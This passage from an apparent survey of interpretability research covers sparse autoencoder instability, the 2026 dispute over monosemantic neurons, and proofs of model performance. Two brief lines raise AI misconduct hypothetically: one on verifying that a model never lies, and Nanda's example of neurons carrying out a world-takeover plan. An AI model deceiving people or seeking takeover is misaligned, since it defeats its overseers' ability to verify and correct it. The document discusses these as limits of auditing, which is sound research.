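Small dictionaries are thus incomplete. To test whether latents in large dictionaries can be broken down further, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the decoder directions of the 49,152-latent SAE. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to represent each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

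The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition leaves out much of each latent. It is also trained with the same kind of objective as an ordinary SAE, so there is no more reason to think its parts are the network's own units. Leask and colleagues accept this, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task rather than proposing a correct one.

### Random seeds

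Fixing the dictionary size doesn't make the features unique either. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160m, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. They paired the latents one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

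By this standard the SAEs shared 42% of their latents. When nine SAEs were compared, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Agreement fell as the dictionary grew or as more latents were active at once, and it rose with longer training. Many of the unshared latents had clear and accurate descriptions, so a single run evidently misses some interpretable directions.

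These results were surprising because earlier work had found less sensitivity to the seed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), for instance, reported that its training was robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier SAEs for GPT-2, which shared over 90% of their latents, were smaller and used ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK.

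Song and colleagues are more optimistic. Their measure of consistency pairs up the directions in two dictionaries and averages the similarity:

PW-MCC = (1/n) max Σ |cos(aᵢ, a′ⱼ)|

where the sum runs over n pairs and the maximum is over all one-to-one pairings. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on the residual stream of Pythia-160m at layer 8, reached about 0.80. This is an average similarity, not a share of latents. If 60% of pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest 0.53, the average would also be 0.80, though 40% of the latents would fail Paulo and Belrose's test.

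The choice of measure doesn't explain the whole difference. Only about 17% of pairs in Song and colleagues' data had a similarity below 0.58, so their SAEs probably agreed more than Paulo and Belrose's. Song and colleagues' SAEs also had half as many latents and were trained on a different part of the network. Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 is an achievable level rather than a typical one. Paulo and Belrose also found TopK SAEs less stable than those with an L1 penalty, while Song and colleagues, who tuned each type separately, found them more stable.

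Latents that were active more often were more consistent, with an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most common. More similar pairs of latents also had descriptions that were closer in meaning. When a language model rated how well the two descriptions matched, from 1 to 10, the least similar pairs averaged 1.7 and the most similar averaged 8.3.

Song and colleagues used synthetic data with known features to test whether consistency indicates correctness. With 16 features in 8 dimensions, TopK SAEs matched the true dictionary with a score of 0.97, against 0.63 for standard SAEs. Random directions in so few dimensions would score roughly 0.6 after the best pairing, so the standard SAEs recovered very little. In Pythia's 768 dimensions, the corresponding score would be below 0.2, so 0.80 is far from chance. When an SAE had twice as many latents as there were features,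 it matched the true dictionary at 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77 because several latents could represent the same feature. When there were ten times more features than latents, these scores dropped to 0.75 and 0.60 respectively. Low agreement between runs can therefore result from an oversized dictionary as well as from incorrect latents.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined how unstable latents differ from stable ones. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with 16,384 latents each. For each latent, they estimated the probability that another SAE contains a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. This probability averaged about 0.75, but for most latents it was near 0 or 1. Latents that recurred in at least 95% of runs were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for those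 that recurred in at most 5%. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones.

Removing unstable latents did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions. It did much less harm than removing stable latents, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for their lower activity. The unstable latents occupied a similar region of activation space in every run, although individual directions within it changed. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the runs often describe the same region with different axes. This seems plausible, but the region is large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so we should expect some overlap between runs.

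They also pooled latents from several runs, removed duplicates and built a new SAE from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. Pooling gives a more reproducible result, as voting on the edges of a circuit does, but it tends to discard rare latents. That would be a serious loss if the behaviour being studied is rare, as dangerous behaviour usually is.

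### Whether features are directions at all

Runs could also disagree because activations aren't made of separate directions in the first place. SAEs presuppose the linear representation hypothesis, which one can state as

h(x) = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) aᵢ

where x is the input, b is a constant vector, aᵢ is a direction that is the same for every input, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i is present. The equation alone excludes nothing, because any activation is a combination of as many independent directions as the layer has neurons. The hypothesis gets its content from what we require of fᵢ: that each one tracks a single property of the input and that few are non-zero at once. A causal version adds that moving the activation along aᵢ makes the network act as if property i were stronger, without affecting the others.

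The evidence for this is mixed. Linear probes detect many properties accurately, and researchers have made models refuse requests by adding a single direction to their activations. But Joshi and colleagues also cite work in which steering along a probe's direction didn't reliably change the model's behaviour, even though the probe was accurate. This result supports the equation but counts against the causal version.

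The best-known counterexamples are circular. Engels and others reported in 2024 that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is day 0, then day j sits at

(cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7))

and moving ahead by some number of days is a rotation. Neither coordinate means anything by itself. The horizontal one, for example, is the same for Tuesday and Sunday. The network that adds numbers modulo 113 also uses sines and cosines of this kind. These cases contradict the idea that every feature has one direction, but the circle still lies in a flat plane, so a weaker hypothesis, on which features are subspaces, survives. It would not survive a property that the network stored in the length of the activation, whatever its direction.

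Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the circles. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that a circle can arise when a network compresses several correlated one-dimensional features into one layer. If that is what happened here, the weekdays might be ordinary one-dimensional features that are correlated because they occur in similar contexts.

If some features are circular, this would help explain why different SAEs learn different latents. To represent a feature that varies continuously around a circle, such as the time of day, an SAE has to cover the circle with separate latents. The number it uses can vary with the size of its dictionary. The latents would work just as well if they were all rotated by a few degrees, so their positions depend on the random seed. Different runs would then find the same plane but different directions within it, which is the pattern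 Gerasimov and colleagues observed.

### Latents from untrained networks

Much of the early enthusiasm for SAEs came from how easy their latents were to describe. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), the learned latents scored higher for interpretability than the baselines. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested such scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using the null-model approach that had already exposed weaknesses in saliency maps and probes.

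They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. One version had random values for all its weights, matched to the mean and variance of the trained weights. Another kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest, and a third was the model before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that its activations had no consistent relation to the text.

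For 100 latents per SAE, a language model described each latent from examples of text that activated it. The language model then judged whether the marked tokens in a passage fitted the description. The scores for trained and randomised models were often similar, especially in the larger models, while the control scored close to chance. Measures of reconstruction quality showed a broadly similar pattern.

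Heap and colleagues found one measure that did separate the trained models from the randomised ones, which was how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models it generally stayed low, because latents responded to one or a few particular tokens. A latent that responds only to the token "the" gets a high score because it is easy to describe, but that score is not evidence of what the network learned.

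The latents from a random network may reflect real structure in the text. Text is sparse, since any particular word is absent from most positions, and a random network may preserve this sparsity. Heap and colleagues use toy models to show that this is plausible, but leave the explanation open. The result undermines high description scores as evidence that an SAE has found something the network computes. Trained models may still have such features, and the differences in spread suggest that they do.

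### SAE latents as probes

Researchers can also judge SAEs by whether they help with a practical task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose probing, because meaningful latents should make it easier to learn a concept from few or poor examples. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They used activations from Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

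For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues selected the 16 or 128 SAE latents whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including ordinary logistic regression and small neural networks. They then imagined a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data, and asked whether this person does better on the test data when SAE probes are among the options. Picking the best SAE probe on the test data would have favoured SAEs unfairly, because there were many to choose from.

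With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. SAE probes also didn't help on average with as few as two training examples or when one class was much rarer than the other. When up to half of the training labels were flipped at random, SAE probes again showed no advantage in a direct comparison with logistic regression. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for instance because the text was in another language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

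This is good evidence against one specific benefit. It is weaker evidence about the main purpose of SAEs, finding concepts that nobody has labelled in advance, because every task came with labels. Kantamneni and colleagues also looked at some exploratory uses, such as spotting mislabelled data and misleading correlations. Simple baselines gave similar results to SAEs on these, although SAEs had seemed promising at first.

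### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that we should treat an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. This applies the pragmatist view of explanation to features.

Song and colleagues reply that even a practical tool needs latents that are consistent across training runs. Otherwise, researchers have to reinterpret the latents after every run, and nobody else can check a published description by training a new SAE. They accept that exploration can start from a single run, but want researchers to show by measurement that latents are consistent before using them in claims about causes or safety.

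Which side is right depends on the claim. A developer can test by experiment whether increasing a latent's activity makes a model refuse requests, because that claim concerns one direction in one model. The result holds even if another SAE divides the space differently. A claim that two runs support equally, such as that a certain plane encodes the day of the week, is also safe. Claiming that a particular latent is the unit the network computes with requires much more evidence. According to Joshi and colleagues, training an SAE establishes only that its latents are a sparse description that reconstructs the data well.

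Paired data can support stronger guarantees. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of inputs that differ in an unknown number of concepts. Under the method's assumptions, the concepts that vary are identifiable up to order and scaling. But if sentiment and topic, for example, always change together in the data, the method can't separate them, so the guarantee depends on having pairs in which one changes without the other.

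Non-uniqueness most undermines the original goal for SAEs. Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and then verify, for example, that it would never lie. This requires a complete list, but in Pythia-160m, about a third of one SAE's latents had no counterpart in eight others, and increasing the dictionary size kept revealing directions that smaller dictionaries had missed. Failing to find a latent for deception in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model has no such feature.

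## The 2026 dispute over how many neurons have one meaning

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders partly because single neurons seemed too muddled to study. Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. He thinks most neurons in modern language models have one main job, so researchers can study the network itself instead of training a second one to untangle it. Goodfire published the essay on 15 October 2026, and *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) cites a version revised on 30 October. The original already included the percentages that started the dispute. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), followed on 10 November, and Cammarata is a co-author.

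Researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to one coherent feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Which label applies depends on what counts as one feature. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which has one meaning at the level of mammals and two at the level of species.

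Polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one explanation for it, but either can occur without the other. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that transformers probably use superposition in the residual stream, but not in their neurons.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier. In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and others described it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual reading, that two unrelated features happened to end up on the same neuron.

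Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V-shapes, which appear in both pointed cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also fires for pool tables, but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

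The V-shape description improves on the old one, because nobody would predict flames or pool tables from "cats and cars". It would be more convincing if someone had chosen the test images before looking at the neuron's responses. It also has to account for the cat legs. If a cat's face activates the neuron much more than an equally sharp V on another object, the shape is only part of the explanation.

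When Cammarata and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. He reports that 99–100% of them are after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that small networks have coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mix unrelated things. These results suggest that uninterpretable late layers are avoidable. They are less informative about what the uninterpretable neurons in the original network were doing, although Cammarata retrained that architecture too and says that its least legible neurons had spread to neighboring features.

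Cammarata also rejects the explanation of the circuit that first introduced many researchers to superposition, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. Later neurons were thought to recover the car feature from the combination, but he says that none do.

### Poles and recursive generalisation

A neuron pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The distinction matters because neurons in many recent language models multiply two numbers. For neuron i,

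aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · h) × (uᵢ · h)

where h is the vector entering the MLP, and gᵢ and uᵢ are two sets of weights. SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to 0 when z is very negative, so the first factor acts as a gate. The second factor can have either sign. If gᵢ · h is 3, for example, the gate is about 2.86, and the activation is 5.7 when uᵢ · h is 2 and −5.7 when it is −2. The neuron adds aᵢ times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so its two poles push the model in opposite directions, and they can respond to quite different text.

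Cammarata uses the term "recursive generalisation" for the way a neuron, as it grows during training, starts to detect things related to what it already detects. His example is a neuron that detected "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He believes this explains most apparent polysemanticity. In another case, a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" also fired on strings of encoded web addresses, which turned out to contain "pr" words once decoded.

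The encoded addresses are a good example of a hidden regularity that an observer could miss. The "do it yourself" case is harder to classify. Each step in the chain makes sense, but the first and last have no feature in common, and with enough patience an observer can connect almost any two things by a chain of associations. So the hypothesis needs a rule for which links are allowed, because without one no counterexample could refute it.

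### What the percentages count

The low figure comes from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI. In 2023 the project used GPT-4 to describe each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, then tested whether a model could predict a neuron's activations from its description alone. By its most lenient measure, 1.7% of the neurons passed. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same network.

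With 500 neurons, the 95% margin of sampling error is about 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. But the 2023 figure counts descriptions that predicted activations well enough, and the new one counts neurons judged to have one main meaning. A neuron can be judged to have one main meaning even if its description predicts its activations poorly. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on the 1% of tokens that concern the *Titanic*, and elsewhere varies unpredictably around 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The description "the *Titanic*" captures every strong activation, yet over ordinary text its predictions correlate at only 0.45 with the real activations.

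The tools also changed. To find out how much of the rise comes from better descriptions, someone would have to score the new descriptions by the 2023 method and judge the old ones by the new criterion.

The most quoted figures concern Qwen3-32B, an open language model. In preliminary audits, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The unit has also changed from neurons to poles. A neuron that responds to boats at one pole and to legal contracts at the other counts as two clean poles, although it is polysemantic by the older standard. Even if we ignore such cases, the share of neurons in which both poles have a single job could be lower than 90%. It would be 81% if the poles were independent.

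Cammarata acknowledges that the number depends on the thresholds chosen. Weak activations tend to add related topics, so a Trump neuron also responds to MAGA hats and to people around Trump. Looking only at strong activations in smaller samples, he puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%. This criterion differs from having one meaning, since a neuron with two related jobs would meet it.

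Other definitions give very different counts. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks each neuron's behaviour into small conditions and groups similar ones, and one version of the method finds about five groups per neuron in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), however, suggests that standard scores exaggerate polysemanticity. When the inputs were words with several senses, about 57% of the input pairs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons shared a word form, so such a neuron may just be detecting the word.

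Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, define a neuron's meaning by what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also on text about the Gospel writer John. It adds "John" in both cases, although it would look like a mixture if judged by those inputs. Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging for Cammarata's view but can't confirm it, because that view is about the percentage of poles, not of cases.

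### The technical companion

Tigges and colleagues studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so their results are not a replication of the 90% figure. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many specialised MLPs, called experts. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts, the language-modelling loss rose by only 2.9%.

They then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and clustered these small circuits into what they call modes. Most neurons have either a single mode or one that is far more causally important than the rest. Their example is a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. Whether it has one meaning depends on whether the shared ending "-ado" counts as a meaning. Counting modes instead of meanings relies less on a reader's sense of what belongs together, but the clustering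 still needs a threshold. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Their tests of descriptions are closer to the 2023 method. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, simulated activations recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablating it.

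These results show that the descriptions contain real information about the neurons, but they are weaker evidence that each neuron has one meaning. In a test with equal numbers of activating and random passages, a description that misses a second meaning, responsible for a tenth of the activating passages, still scores 95% if it makes no other mistakes. Random passages are also easy to tell apart from activating ones. A test of the description "Colorado" should require it to distinguish passages about Colorado from passages about similar places, such as Utah.

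An outside check supports part of the sparsity result but makes it harder to interpret. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the research group inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The group also calculates that, in the model Tigges and colleagues tested, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%, if the count includes an always-active expert that they had left untouched.

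Neurons may still be as good a unit of analysis as the alternatives. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a similar result for transcoders, which learn sparse features that approximate an MLP's computation. The strongest neuron activations explain most of the MLP's computation and are about as interpretable as the transcoders' features. However, transcoders also represent many interpretable concepts that don't correspond to single neurons.

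### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay uses too loose a definition of a neuron with one meaning. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he doesn't think the work significantly changes the overall picture. Other sceptics urged caution until the companion appeared, because the language-model audit was preliminary.

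Cammarata concedes much of this in the essay, which he calls a working hypothesis. He describes the single score as a rough guide and says he included it because early reviewers felt lost without a number. He doesn't think much depends on whether, say, similar idioms in two languages count as one thing, and he cares more about why things share a neuron. He adds that a neuron's apparent second meaning often disappears on inspection. For example, the seemingly unrelated activations of a *Titanic* neuron often came just before the word "boat", which the tool had missed because it only looked at earlier text.

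That is a fair answer to someone who wants a precise percentage, but it doesn't fully answer Nanda, because whether neurons rarely mix unrelated things depends on what counts as related. The *Titanic* example also shows only one kind of error, in which an analyst misses a connection that closer inspection would reveal. An analyst who expects to find a connection may also make the opposite error and stop looking for exceptions too early.

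Nanda's other objection would stand even if every percentage were right. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that understanding some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might help to carry out a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Cammarata replies that understanding compounds, as in a crossword, because each explained neuron constrains the explanations of its neighbours. This may well speed up the work, but it doesn't guarantee a complete picture. If a model needs 286,000 neurons for one token and 3% of them are unexplained, that is more than 8,000 unexplained neurons.

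### Turning the claim into a test

A test would first need a definition of "one meaning" that nobody can adjust after seeing the neurons. The definition would have to specify the unit (neuron or pole), the range of activations, and which kinds of link make two inputs related. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) shows that this is practical for the narrower question of which neurons in a code model respond to a given Python construct. Wilam states in advance how he generates the prompts, draws them twice to measure noise, and sets his thresholds before taking any readings.

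The descriptions would then have to predict activations on new text, including weak activations and near misses. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a simple version of this test, in which a language model describes a neuron and then classifies ten active and ten silent examples it hasn't seen. An older article on InceptionV1's *curve detectors* tested more strictly for secondary functions. It classified images across the whole range of activation strengths and concluded that any secondary function would have to be rare.

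The null model matters most for Nanda's complaint. Tigges and colleagues use random directions as baselines. Another baseline could mix passages that strongly activate one neuron with passages that strongly activate an unrelated one, and present them to labellers as if they all came from a single neuron. If labellers find "one main job" in many of these mixtures, the definition is too loose, and how often they do indicates how far to discount the 90%.

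The labellers should be independent of the essay's author and should not know which cases are artificial. Their raw agreement would mean little by itself, because two people who each answer "one job" at random 90% of the time would agree on 82% of neurons. *DUNE* (2026) avoids descriptions by asking a language-model judge to spot the passage that doesn't belong with four that activate the neuron.

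Finally, the description should predict the effect of switching the neuron off or forcing it on. For the neuron that adds "John", switching it off should make "John" less likely for both the password tool and the Gospel, and change little where the neuron is normally inactive. Backup components could hide the effect, so a failed prediction would need further checking. The inneratom-ai group has announced a labelling study of the 90% claim.

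## Proofs of model performance and the cost of computing explanations

A description that predicts a neuron's behaviour on new text may still fail on text that nobody tried. A proof can cover every input in a stated domain. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed the strictest standard so far on this basis: an explanation is good to the extent that it shortens a proof about the network. (The axioms of Palumbo and colleagues require only that an explanation hold up on a test set.)

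The theorem to prove has the form

average accuracy over all inputs ≥ b

and its proof has two parts. One is a mathematical argument that a certain computation, run on the weights of any network of this design, returns a number no higher than the network's true accuracy. The other is the record of running that computation on the network in question. The record makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure length by the number of arithmetic operations. The longest proof runs the network on every input and gets its exact accuracy. The shortest sets b = 0, which is always true and useless.

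An explanation lets a proof skip cases. The proof must assume the most damaging value for anything the explanation leaves out, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Ordinary ablation tries only one value, such as zero or an average. The two methods give different results in the "A or B" network, where both components copy the input. A proof based on the circuit {A} must allow B to take any value. When the input is 1, A is 1 and the output is certain to be right. When the input is 0, the proof cannot rule out that B is 1, so this case counts as a failure. If the two inputs are equally likely, {A} certifies 50% accuracy and {A, B} certifies 100%, although both circuits pass the usual ablation test perfectly.

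### The maximum of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, which differed only in their random seed, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Their average accuracy is 99.92%.

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. In the list (40, 12, 5, 38), 40 therefore gets about 12 times as much attention as 38, and about 92% of the total, so the network outputs 40.

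The next proof uses only part of this explanation, namely that the head's output is a weighted average over the numbers in the list and that their order hardly matters. Take any wrong answer j for the list above. If we leave order aside, the network prefers j to 40 only if

c + s(12) + s(5) > 0

where s(t) is the push that a number t gives towards j and away from 40, and c is the combined push from the 40 and the final 38. (These are the pushes before the attention weights are scaled to add up to 1, and scaling doesn't change the sign.) The sum is the average of c + 2s(12) and c + 2s(5), which belong to the lists (40, 12, 12, 38) and (40, 5, 5, 38). If the network gets both of those right, neither sum is positive for any j, so it gets the original list right too.

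The proof therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To count them, let m be the largest number and ignore the order of the first three positions. If the last number is also m, the first three positions hold between zero and three copies of some smaller number, which gives 1 + 3m cases. If the last number is one of the m smaller ones, the first three positions must include m, which leaves room for at most two copies of another number and gives 1 + 2m cases for each choice of last number. Together that is

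(1 + 3m) + m(1 + 2m) = 2m² + 4m + 1

cases for each m. Adding these up from m = 0 to m = 63 gives 178,816, about 94 times fewer than the full set of lists. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary. It also multiplies the network's matrices together once and reuses the results, so the total saving is much larger, from about 2⁴⁷ operations to about 2²⁵.

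Shorter proofs use the rest of the explanation. Numbers well below the maximum get very little attention, so these proofs can treat them all as the most harmful one. They then don't need a separate case for each "other" number, which leaves at most 6,301 combinations. However, they count any list whose second-largest number is too close to the largest as a failure, even if the network gets it right.

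### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

Gross and colleagues ran 102 proof strategies on each of the 151 networks: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the shorter, sub-cubic proofs. They repeated this on 604 more networks, some of which handle lists of up to 20 numbers. The table gives the average certified accuracy for some of the strategies.

| Proof strategy | Operations, 4 numbers | Certified accuracy, 4 numbers | Operations, 20 numbers | Certified accuracy, 20 numbers |
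|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2¹⁴⁸ | infeasible |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2²⁴ | 56.1% |
| Sub-cubic, without averaging first | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2²⁴ | 48.6% |
| Sub-cubic, cheapest treatment of attention scores | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2²⁴ | 32.2% |

Brute force on lists of 20 numbers would take about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, while the cubic proof takes under two minutes.

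"Averaging first" is a trick for bounding the sum of two parts of the network. Suppose the proof needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can vary only two variables at a time. Let f be 10 when y = 1 and −10 when y = 2, and let g be the reverse, so that the sum is always 0. Minimising f and g separately gives −20, because the two minima occur at different values of y. If we first subtract g's average over z from g and add it to f, the separate minima sum to 0, which is the correct answer. The trick works well when g hardly depends on z, which is the kind of fact an explanation supplies. For lists of four numbers, it doubles the certified accuracy with almost no extra computation.

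To measure how much of a network a proof leaves unexplained, Gross and colleagues count the values that the proof has to look up case by case. The count is about 2³⁰ for brute force, 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof and 2¹² or 2¹³ for the others. They conclude that shorter proofs need more understanding. This is partly true by construction, since a proof that looks up fewer values is usually shorter.

Comparing networks gives better evidence that more accurate explanations tend to give tighter bounds. Many of the short proofs replace the table of attention scores with a single pattern, "larger numbers get more attention". This pattern is on average about 620 times as strong as the next one in the table, but the ratio varies between networks. When it is higher, the explanation is more accurate, and the same proof strategy tends to certify a higher accuracy for the network. The correlation is moderate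 (R² = 0.41 for the strategy with the clearest trend). *Evaluating Explanations* recommends the method because proof length reflects an explanation's simplicity and the tightness of the bound reflects its accuracy.

A random sample would estimate these networks' accuracy with far less computation. With 10,000 random lists, the margin of error is about 0.06 percentage points, while the cubic proof's bound is nearly 5 points too low. A proof is useful mainly because it can rule out failures too rare to appear in a sample and because it measures how good the explanation is.

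### How small errors weaken a bound

The network computes its attention scores by multiplying several weight matrices. The single-pattern approximation works well when applied to their product. Approximating each matrix before multiplying would take less computation, and the actual error would still be small, but the proof has to allow for the worst way the separate errors could combine. Gross and colleagues found this worst case to be orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound on accuracy trivial.

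The gap grows with the number of errors. If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, they mostly cancel and their sum is typically about 1. A proof that can't show this cancellation must allow for a sum of 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, readable reason why the errors cancel. If they are right, people could understand everything important about a network and still have no short proof of its performance.

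Gross and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their proofs. They couldn't find a much shorter way to check the part of the network that copies numbers. They treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although real computers round, and leave that gap to future work. They also learned nothing qualitatively new about the networks from the proofs.

### Networks with an MLP

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied the MLP in transformers that add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. The earlier networks had no MLP. Other researchers had already described the inputs and outputs of such an MLP, but not how it computes the outputs from the inputs. The inputs contain waves that depend on (a + b)/2, and the outputs contain waves of twice that frequency.

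Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral. For each of a few frequencies k,

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π and c is a candidate answer. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron has its own value of φ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. The network has 512 neurons, so the rectangles approximate the integral closely.

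This explanation gives a bound on the MLP's error without running it on all 3,481 pairs of inputs. The curve can't rise or fall faster than a known rate, so the width of each rectangle limits its error. The proven bounds on the relative error range from 0.48 to 0.70 for the four frequencies in the main network, against actual errors of 0.03 to 0.05. A bound below 1 shows that the integral explains something, but it doesn't guarantee that the network gives the right answer. The proof is loose because it doesn't account for how rectangles that are too wide in one place partly offset gaps in another. In other networks of the same kind where the approximation was good, the median bound was 0.40, compared with 0.85 without the explanation.

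According to the accepted account of these networks, the signal for the right answer should nearly vanish for some pairs of a and b, because it contains the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|. In the trained network, it doesn't. The analysis by Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second wave in each neuron, at twice the neuron's main frequency, which strengthens the signal for the pairs where the main wave contributes little.

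### Choosing between rival explanations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses proofs to compare existing, competing explanations. The networks combine two permutations of five objects into one, like shuffling five cards twice and naming the single shuffle that would have the same effect. There are 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs. One group of researchers had explained such networks through matrices that represent the permutations, and another through cosets, which are sets of permutations that a neuron treats alike. Wu and colleagues found additional structure that accounts for both observations.

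Their proof works in four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Find the idealised network's margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and the highest score of a wrong one.
3. Find an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Certify every pair of inputs for which the margin is larger than that limit.

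The idealised network's symmetry gives it the same margin on all 14,400 pairs, so step 2 requires running it only once. The proof is valid even if the explanation is false, but a false explanation produces an idealised network unlike the real one, so step 4 certifies few pairs or none.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Using their explanation, they certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them in about a third of the time brute force takes (0.75 seconds against 2.20). They could certify nothing for roughly half of the networks. When they inspected these failures, they found that many of the networks deviated from the explanation in ways they would have missed without the proofs, such as lacking some of the neurons it requires.

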